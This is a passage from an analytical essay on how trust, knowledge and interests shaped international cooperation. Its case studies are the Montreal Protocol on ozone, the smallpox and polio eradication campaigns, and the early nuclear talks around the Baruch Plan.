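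The political scientist Brian Rathbun argues for the opposite direction, that trust helps produce institutions, in a 2011 article, *Before Hegemony*, and a book the following year. The title is a retort to Keohane's view that institutions produce trust. If that view were complete, Rathbun argues, the most distrustful politicians should be the keenest on international institutions. He looked at the American debates over the League of Nations, the United Nations and NATO and found roughly the reverse. Politicians who believed that other countries were generally trustworthy favored broad and binding organizations because they didn't fear being exploited. Distrustful politicians wanted looser commitments or none.

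This evidence is historical, so Rathbun has to infer trust from ideology and speeches, and American parties differed in many other ways that could explain how they voted. But he has found a real gap in the laboratory work. In all of these experiments, the experimenter sets the rules, payments and penalties in advance, so the players never have to decide whether to create them. States do have to decide, and some willingness to go first may be needed before an institution exists to reward it. That gives generalized trust among leaders a role when institutions are founded, but it gives no reason to think that the public has to become more trusting first.

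At least one study outside the laboratory also casts doubt on broader claims about the benefits of public trust. *Cooperation without Culture* compared countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that generalized trust had no effect on murder rates after accounting for economic development, inequality and geopolitics. A low murder rate is an odd measure of cooperation, and trust might still work indirectly through the economy. Even so, if trust had a strong general effect, the study should have found some sign of it.

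### From students to states

One objection to these experiments is that most of the players were students and the sums were trivial. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, players earned an average of €13.08. Small stakes may matter less than they seem to. Romano and colleagues paid real money to some participants in Brazil, India and Poland and let others play for imaginary units, and found no difference in how much people gave or how much they favored compatriots. But the real payments were worth only a few minutes' wages, so the comparison can't show how people behave when the stake is a country's energy supply or its lead in a weapon.

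A bigger problem is that the players were equals. Ten students in identical positions can see at once that 15 chips each is fair, and over half of those who knew the threshold chose exactly that number. Countries differ in wealth, exposure and blame, and each tends to prefer the rule that costs it least. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with unequal sums of €20 to €60 and split the burden unfairly. In Dannenberg and colleagues' games with an uncertain threshold, groups that shared the burden less equally generally raised less money. The high success rates with a known threshold are therefore probably an upper limit for real governments.

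States also act through representatives who answer to people at home. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, tried to capture this by dividing groups of eighteen into six "countries" of three players each. In such a game, as in climate diplomacy, an extortionate player pays less than a fair share and leaves the others no better option than to cover the shortfall.

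The differences between versions of the game should carry over best, because they depend more on the structure of the incentives than on who is playing. One such difference is that an unknown threshold hurts cooperation much more than an unknown loss does. This appeared among German students, and the harm from an unknown threshold also appeared among Australians. The exact success rates and the 15.8 chips should not carry over at all.

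States have a large advantage over the students because they can change the rules of the game. The groups in Magdeburg couldn't penalize members for breaking a pledge or exclude free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg thought governments should do this when the fear of disaster is too vague to make countries cooperate. They suggested trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty, which can work whether or not scientists know where the threshold lies. Their example was the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

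## Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the usual example of global cooperation that worked. Every country has joined, and in November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, credited it with phasing out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Both schools count it as evidence. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits policymakers who "listened to science", while Barrett credits incentives that made it costly to stay out.

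### From warning to treaty

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air where ozone shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the gases are not toxic and react with almost nothing. That stability also lets them drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

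Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is not used up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 this was a prediction from chemistry, since nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays within a few years. Delegates from 33 countries and the European Community met in Washington in March 1977 but agreed only on research. Meanwhile, industry found new uses for CFCs, and by 1984 world production was higher than before the bans.

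In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and data but set no limits on CFCs. The countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted everyone else to ban them too. The European Community, whose firms had plenty of spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side had proposed the rule that would cost it least. Some Europeans also suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them, while Americans resented Europe's failure to follow their ban.

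Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole".

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries promised to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

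### What the negotiators knew

When negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, others the solar cycle or a change in the movement of air. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) presented the treaty as an example of policy made "under conditions of risk and uncertainty".

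The treaty negotiations had a common scientific starting point. In 1986 about 150 scientists completed an assessment for several agencies, including NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. They agreed that CFCs were building up in the air, that they would stay there for decades or longer, and that continued growth in emissions would eventually thin the ozone layer. The amount of thinning was far less certain. Successive reports from the US National Academy of Sciences had put the eventual loss at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. So the official forecast was milder shortly before the treaty than in the earlier years when governments did little.

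The negotiators therefore had shared understanding in the sense used here, but they didn't agree on how large the danger was or how deep the cuts should be. The American delegation first proposed an eventual cut of about 95 percent, while the Europeans wanted little more than a freeze. The 50 percent figure was a compromise between governments, not the result of a scientific calculation.

Proof of what caused the hole came soon afterwards. In August and September 1987, scientists flew instruments into it from Punta Arenas in Chile and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. They announced the results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. These findings came too late to explain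 why governments signed in 1987, but they help explain why the same governments agreed in London in June 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

### A network with people in the right offices

Haas applied his theory of epistemic communities to this episode in his 1992 paper *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. He argued that a transnational network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced when and how strictly governments regulated CFCs. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They worked partly by persuading individuals and partly by gaining control of the channels through which governments made decisions.

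*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Molina, Rowland and Farman alongside the chemist Paul Crutzen and Robert Watson of NASA. It also includes Benedick and John Negroponte, who ran the State Department bureau in charge of the talks. Their inclusion helps explain how a theory about invisible gases reached an American administration that generally disliked regulation. It also makes Haas's claim harder to test, because a network that includes the man who negotiated for the United States is almost certain to have influenced American policy.

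The reversal by DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, is clearer evidence. In the 1970s the company had promised to stop making CFCs if credible science showed that they endangered health. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The scientific panel published its conclusions on March 15, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. Neither the treaty's terms nor the price of substitutes had changed in those three weeks.

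Haas's account explains Britain and France less well. Their officials could read the same assessments as the Americans, and a British team had discovered the ozone hole, yet both governments resisted deep cuts until after 1987. The network may have been weaker in London and Paris, which would fit his account, but both countries also had large CFC producers with export markets to protect.

### What the parties stood to gain

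The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the treaty's value to Americans, most of which came from the skin cancer deaths it would prevent over more than a century.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US makes the cuts alone | about $1.4 trillion | about $21 billion |
| Other countries join the protocol | about $3.6 trillion | about $21 billion |

In the ten-country prisoner's dilemma, a country that pays 5 gets back only 1 of the benefit it creates. By contrast, the United States could expect benefits of more than sixty times its costs even if no other country acted. The cuts would have been worth making even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold. That is a good reason why uncertain forecasts did not stop the Americans, and it fits the laboratory finding that people can tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is large compared with the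 cost of preventing it. The United States also stood to gain about $2 trillion by getting other countries to join, which gave it a selfish reason to lead.

The EPA finished this analysis after the signing, so the exact figures didn't influence the negotiations. But President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1987, during a cabinet dispute in which Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The economists' conclusion helped supporters of a treaty win the dispute.

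DuPont also had reasons to favor a treaty before it changed its position in 1988. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its revenue. It had largely stopped research on substitutes around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and no customer had a reason to switch. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and it supported international limits. National rules would have hurt only American producers, whereas a worldwide limit would also bind their European rivals and favor whichever firm had the best substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, particularly emphasizes companies' power over technology. He accepts that governments forced some of the innovation, but he objects to accounts in which governments set the standards and companies merely adapt.

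In *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used each country's vulnerability to the damage and the cost of reducing its emissions to predict whether it would push for strict rules.

| | Cheap to cut | Expensive to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Highly vulnerable | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Less vulnerable | Bystander | Dragger |

The scheme does fairly well for a theory with two variables, but it misplaces some important countries. It classifies the United States as an intermediate, though the Americans pushed harder for controls than almost any other country. It classifies West Germany as a dragger, though its government came to favor strong controls. The scheme can account for some later changes of position, since cheaper substitutes move a country toward the left of the table.

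### The price of staying out

Even a very profitable treaty can suffer from free riding. If industrial countries stopped making CFCs, firms elsewhere could build factories and sell CFCs to anyone who still wanted them. The negotiators dealt with this by requiring members to restrict trade with non-members, first in the chemicals and later in products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so an outsider would lose access to most of the market from the start.

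The ten-country example shows why Barrett considers this so important. Suppose that every country that pays also restricts trade with those that don't, and that each such restriction costs a refuser 1. If *m* other countries have joined, refusing still saves 4 but now costs *m*, so joining is better when

*m* > 4.

A country will stay out if it expects to be the only one to join, but will join once five others have. The restrictions have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A large founding group then solves most of the remaining problem, and members may never have to carry out the threat.

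The calculation leaves out what members lose when they cut off trade, and those losses are often why governments don't follow through on sanctions. The threat to cut off trade was believable here because members with their own CFC factories were glad to keep out cheaper competitors. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, stayed out at first but joined in 1992.

Trade restrictions looked less fair to countries that had done little to cause the damage. China and India planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and neither signed in 1987. Their governments first wanted a firm commitment that they would receive money and technology. At the London meeting in 1990, industrial countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs developing countries face in meeting their obligations. They promised $160 million for the first three years and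 another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill. *International ozone policies* (2012) treats this way of bringing in poorer countries as the most innovative part of the effort. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's work from 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

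### How far each account goes

Knowledge came first in one sense, because no government could have had an interest in cutting CFCs before Molina and Rowland explained what the gases did to the ozone layer. The EPA's estimate of trillions of dollars in benefits also depends on the scientists' models. This supports Haas's point that states have to find out what their interests are on technical questions. His account also better explains DuPont's reversal in March 1988 and the move from a 50 percent cut to a ban.

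But interests explain better than the science does why some countries resisted. China and India had access to the evidence in 1987 but joined only after the London meeting had offered to pay. Britain and France had the same reports as the United States but moved more slowly. Interests also explain why the first treaty came when industry expected substitutes, even though forecast ozone losses had shrunk since 1979.

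In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that many countries had cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s earlier and further than the protocol required, which suggests that the early limits mostly matched what governments were already willing to do. This is a fair criticism of the original 50 percent cut, but it is much less persuasive for the complete bans that followed, or for China and India, which had good economic reasons to increase their emissions.

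The episode is consistent with the modest form of premise 3, that experts and officials must roughly agree before governments can write a sensible treaty. It counts against the stronger form, because the treaty worked even though the main parties suspected each other's motives and most of the world's people had probably never heard of CFCs.

### Tightening without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. Governments could strengthen them quickly because the protocol has different rules for changing existing limits than for adding new chemicals.

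Members can use a procedure called an *adjustment* to speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list. They first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice, members have always reached consensus. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notification, without ratification, and a country can escape it only by leaving the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

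In London, the members both adjusted the CFC schedule from a half cut to a full phase-out and amended the protocol to cover more chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the CFC deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, so governments get new evidence and a chance to act on it.

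The latest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

### The return of CFC-11

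The protocol has no international inspectors. Each government reports its own production and trade, and the largest known violation did not appear in these records. When a country misses its targets, a committee follows up, usually with a plan and an offer of help.

By 2010 the worldwide ban on making CFCs for ordinary uses was complete, and reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues announced that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but not enough to explain the change. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, so somebody was probably making it again. The difference in concentration between the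 northern and southern hemispheres had grown, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that the gas was coming from eastern Asia.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind models and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was around half of the global rise, and the monitoring network was too sparse to locate the rest.

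Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 the scientists reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and were back near their earlier level. Publicity and pressure were enough, without trade penalties from other governments, probably because Beijing had little to gain by protecting a few small chemical plants. A government that had ordered the production itself might have responded differently.

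The violation took five or six years to detect. In the repeated ten-country game, a delay that long would tempt a government with a discount factor of 0.8 to cheat, but not one with a discount factor of 0.9. Detection could easily have taken longer, because the scientists who found the violation worked for research programs outside the treaty's reporting system.

That kind of checking is now under strain. In Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the protocol's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on terms for the host countries. They then faced another unexplained gap, between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts scientists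 find in the air.

### The state of the ozone layer

The ozone layer heals slowly because CFCs last so long. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. Scientists preparing the 2026 assessment told governments that chlorine and bromine from the controlled chemicals were still declining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

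The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. According to WMO's 2026 bulletin, the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the Antarctic. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

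The main worry about the dates is the protocol's original exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Its drafters expected this use to shrink and almost none of the gas to escape. Instead, use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent leaks out rather than the assumed 0.5 percent, according to an April 2026 study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

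## Eradicating smallpox, and the unfinished work on polio

The ozone treaty carried a threat to cut off trade with countries that stayed out. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, had no such threat to make, but its campaign eradicated smallpox even though the two main backers, the United States and the Soviet Union, were in the middle of the Cold War. A later campaign against polio has had similar aims and far more money, but it is now 26 years past its first deadline.

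### A Soviet proposal and an American delay

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Edward Jenner discovered a vaccine in 1796, and by the 1950s Europe and North America had largely got rid of the disease, but it still circulated in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's governing assembly to eradicate it everywhere.

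Zhdanov based his case on cost, according to *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Manela's history of the campaign. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. Rich countries had to keep vaccinating for as long as travelers could bring the virus back, and a single worldwide campaign would be cheaper than vaccinating indefinitely. Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

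The American delegates showed little enthusiasm. Their government was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no part, and it regarded the smallpox plan as a bid for influence, which it partly was. The assembly adopted the goal in 1959 but provided almost no money. For several years the program had $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for most of the developing world. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) disputes the usual story that the effort gathered strength only in the mid-1960s. Its argument may well hold for particular countries and regions, but the central budget was tiny.

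By 1962 several American public health specialists were calling smallpox the best candidate for eradication, since mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide that the malaria campaign relied on. Their government did nothing until 1965, when the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation in poorer countries and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap way to show goodwill. That May he said the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975. This fits Haas's theory of expert influence only in part, because the experts had a plan ready but the government adopted it only when the president had an unrelated problem to solve.

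Experts also disagreed about eradication. The biologist René Dubos predicted in 1965 that eradication programs would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves". Marcolino Candau, WHO's director general, feared a second public failure after malaria. In 1966, when smallpox was killing up to two million people a year, he asked for $2.4 million to fight it. When rich countries complained about the total budget, he offered to cut it. Developing countries took the original request at face value and pushed it through by the narrowest margin of any budget vote in WHO's history.

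### Vaccinating in rings

Zhdanov had proposed compulsory vaccination of whole populations, and the intensified program that began in 1967 also aimed at first to vaccinate everybody. When this proved impractical, its staff switched to *surveillance and containment*, often called ring vaccination:

1. Health workers search for cases and encourage people to report them.
2. When they find an outbreak, a team vaccinates the people living within a certain distance of it.
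3. The team watches for new cases and vaccinates around those too, until the virus has nobody left to infect.

Freeze-dried vaccine made this possible in hot places without reliable refrigeration. Smallpox was also easier to eradicate because it had no animal host, survivors were immune for life, and nearly everyone who caught it without immunity developed symptoms. Only people with symptoms could pass it on, so health workers could locate the virus by looking for the rash.

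Ring vaccination greatly reduced the number of people who had to cooperate. Suppose a district of a million people has ten infected villages of 1,000 people each. Mass vaccination would require all million people to agree to be vaccinated, while ring vaccination would require only the 10,000 people in those villages to agree. The other 990,000 would only need to report any suspicious rash they saw.

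Inside the rings, though, almost everybody had to accept vaccination, and the teams used persuasion, payment, legal pressure and occasionally force. Lawrence Brilliant, who worked on the campaign in India, recalled breaking into a tribal leader's home at night with a team of vaccinators. The man thought it was his religious duty to refuse, and they vaccinated him after a violent struggle. Manela considers such force unusual and describes most resistance as individual and unorganized. Most of the more than 150,000 field workers were local people, which must have helped. A study in Togo and Dahomey (now Benin) found that traditional beliefs were a poor predictor of refusal, and that suspicion of outsiders and of the government, which people associated with taxes and conscription, was a better one.

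### Who gained and who paid

Disease control normally invites free riding, because when one country vaccinates, its neighbors face less risk and have less reason to vaccinate. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, argued that eradication differs because everyone can stop paying for vaccination once a disease is gone everywhere. Eradication is an assurance game if each country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have. If the last country would still prefer not to, it is a prisoner's dilemma and needs enforcement, which WHO can't provide.

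Smallpox was close to the best case. The table uses Barrett's estimates, except for spending by countries that still had smallpox, which comes from Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| International funding, whole campaign | about $100 million |
| Spending by countries that still had smallpox | about $200 million |
| Benefit to the world | $1.35 billion a year |
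| Benefit to the United States, mostly from ending vaccination | $150 million a year |
| Benefit to India, mostly from fewer infections | about $150 million a year |
| Extra cost to India of eliminating the disease | about $17 million |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, $1.35 billion a year forever is worth $45 billion today, or 450 times the international funding. The American share alone is worth about $5 billion, so the United States would have come out far ahead even if it had paid the entire international bill. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American spending on smallpox control much lower, at $15 million to $20 million a year. But even $15 million a year is worth $500 million at the same rate, or five times the international bill, so Barrett's point holds with either estimate.

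The United States spent $32 million on the campaign, according to CSIS, and also sent more than 100 technical staff. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses, most of them directly to the countries that needed them.

Eradication was difficult because every country had to stop the virus. Suppose thirty countries each have an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all thirty succeed is only about 21 percent. If outside help raises each country's chance to 99 percent, the overall chance rises to about 74 percent. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to spend money in the places with the worst clinics and roads.

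Punishment would have been useless in many of those places. India had plenty to gain from eliminating smallpox and had tried to do it alone, but it lacked the technical and managerial skill. The problem was closer to reluctance in Brazil and many African countries, which declined to start vaccination programs in the early years. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on lessons for malaria, the dedicated smallpox funding of 1967 gave countries a reason to expand their efforts.

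Despite returns like these, the campaign was always short of money, and other donors, Sweden above all, had to fill the gaps. Barrett thought the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and partly because it thought they should. The benefits were also spread so thinly that no group of voters lobbied for them. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that the effort "very nearly failed", which casts doubt on the view that states reliably act on their interests once the payoffs are right.

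### How far the superpowers trusted each other

Donald Henderson, the American who ran the program from Geneva, badly needed Soviet vaccine. Soviet officials had objected to his appointment because the campaign had been their idea. When he asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of their delegation, to keep the donations coming, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out, found him honest and a good scientist, and would support him fully.

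This trust was limited to one man and one purpose. It came after both governments had backed the campaign, so it can't explain why they agreed to it, though it may help explain why the arrangement lasted. Much of the rest of the arrangement could be checked. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective, Henderson raised the problem privately and the two sides fixed it. Before each annual assembly he briefed both delegations, then relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda so that he could embarrass countries that were falling behind.

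The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other in general. American officials told anti-communists at home that disease bred communism and that health aid would fight it. The Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon while it helped to eradicate the disease. Henderson later remembered the collaboration as almost free of friction, but Manela found in the archives that it was more fragile. It held because neither side could gain much by cheating on this project. If the Soviet government had knowingly shipped useless vaccine, smallpox would have kept entering the country from its neighbors. Each government could also give WHO credit that it would not have given its rival.

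The last natural case occurred in 1977. Experts certified eradication in late 1979, and WHO declared it on May 8, 1980, 22 years after Zhdanov's proposal. The program had no serious budget for nearly the first half of that time.

### Polio and the missing parents

In 1988 the same assembly voted to eradicate polio by 2000. Cases had fallen 99 percent by then, but the virus survived, and the program has spent more than $18 billion in total, according to CSIS. Governments' incentives look much as they did for smallpox. In 2004 Barrett reported that ending polio vaccination would save the world an expected $1.5 billion a year, including about $230 million for the United States.

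Polio's biology makes it much harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only about one in 200 infected children shows visible symptoms, so by the time a health worker sees a paralyzed child, the virus may have spread widely. Vaccinators therefore have to reach nearly every young child in the area repeatedly, not just the people around known cases. Parents also have less reason to accept vaccination as the disease gets rarer, and *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on eliminating infectious diseases, points out that refusers make up a growing share of the people the virus can still infect.

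In Pakistan, militants had long claimed that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilize Muslims. In 2011, while looking for Osama bin Laden, the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from the children in a compound where it suspected bin Laden was living. *The Guardian* exposed the ruse that July, two months after American forces had killed him. This gave militants a more credible argument against vaccination, and the Pakistani Taliban began telling parents that polio workers might be spies.

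Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the damage using survey records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared children born after the exposure with older children, whose parents had probably already decided whether to vaccinate them. They then tested whether vaccination fell further in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban. This difference-in-differences design cancels out fixed differences between districts and changes that affected the whole country. It assumes that vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district, and the figures for children born earlier support that assumption.

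Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. For polio and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, girls' rates fell about three percentage points more than boys', which fits the sterilization rumor. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly in both groups of districts, so the most likely explanation is that parents refused the vaccines, not that vaccinators stayed away. Polio cases also rose more where Islamist support was stronger, but this result is less certain because cases were rare and the data were coarse.

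The method can't separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from the effect of the propaganda that exploited it. It also misses any fall in vaccination that was equal across the country. The survey left out the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where distrust was probably worst. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* describes another survey, in which 25 percent of residents in those areas trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 percent in areas with little conflict.

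The effect was weaker among children born after mid-2012. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this may be because vaccinators had started working with local religious leaders and carrying religious rulings in favor of vaccines. But the suspicion did not disappear. For *Developing a three-dimensional narrative to counter polio vaccine refusal in Charsadda*, Khan, Ashfaq and colleagues (2020) interviewed polio workers and parents who had refused the vaccine in one northwestern district. They found that the main reason for refusal was fear of American and Jewish conspiracies.

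### Polio in late 2026

Wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The two countries had 52 cases in 2025, 31 of them in Pakistan (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). After four national campaigns that reached more than 45 million children, Pakistan had confirmed only six cases for 2026 by early October, five of them in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghanistan had 42 by October 23, twice its 2025 total. Afghan health authorities blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026).

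Donors are reducing their support while polio cases remain. Britain has decided to end its direct funding of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the international partnership that runs the campaign. Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reported doctors' warnings that this could weaken the worldwide effort while vaccination rates are falling and sewage tests are detecting the virus more often. Britain will still benefit from eradication if other donors make up the difference, but otherwise it may save a little now and have to keep paying for vaccination indefinitely.

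### Whose trust mattered

American and Soviet officials needed less trust in each other because they could test each other's vaccine, count cases and see who had sent what. A mother in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa has to rely far more on trust when a stranger brings polio drops to her door. She can't test the drops, and if her child stays healthy, she can't tell whether they worked or the child was lucky. She has to judge the person offering them and whoever sent that person.

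Premise 3 therefore fails for the superpowers, which needed only narrow, checkable trust, but it comes much closer to the truth when a response depends on millions of people who can each refuse. Even then, people only need to believe that this vaccinator, with this vaccine, will not harm their children. They do not need to trust strangers in general or think well of the West. A local cleric can probably do more to build that belief than a foreign government can, though a foreign government can certainly damage it.

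Trust explains only part of the difference between the two campaigns. Polio would be harder to eradicate than smallpox even if every parent accepted the vaccine, because most infections cause no symptoms and because war and migration keep vaccinators from some children. But the symptomless infections also make each refusal matter more. Smallpox teams could tolerate many refusals outside the rings they vaccinated around known cases, while polio teams have to persuade nearly every household wherever the virus survives.

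## Limiting nuclear weapons between rivals

American and Soviet officials could test each other's vaccine during the smallpox campaign. When the two governments first discussed nuclear weapons, in 1946, neither could see what the other was building, and the talks failed within months. They later signed several treaties and destroyed thousands of missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

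### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a coming arms race and urged them to begin talks with Moscow on international control. He persuaded neither, and Roosevelt came to think Bohr might be a security risk. The idea got much further after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, though Soviet diplomats had put the subject last on a long agenda, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

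Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented the American plan on June 14, 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a speech that Williams (2005) quotes in an essay on the plan. Baruch proposed three main things:

- A new UN body would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest.
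- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.
- The system would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed first and then relied on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. In December the commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

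Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, saw why Moscow would refuse. He told President Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had got, or how much uranium the country had. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Inspectors might also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Stalin had in any case committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

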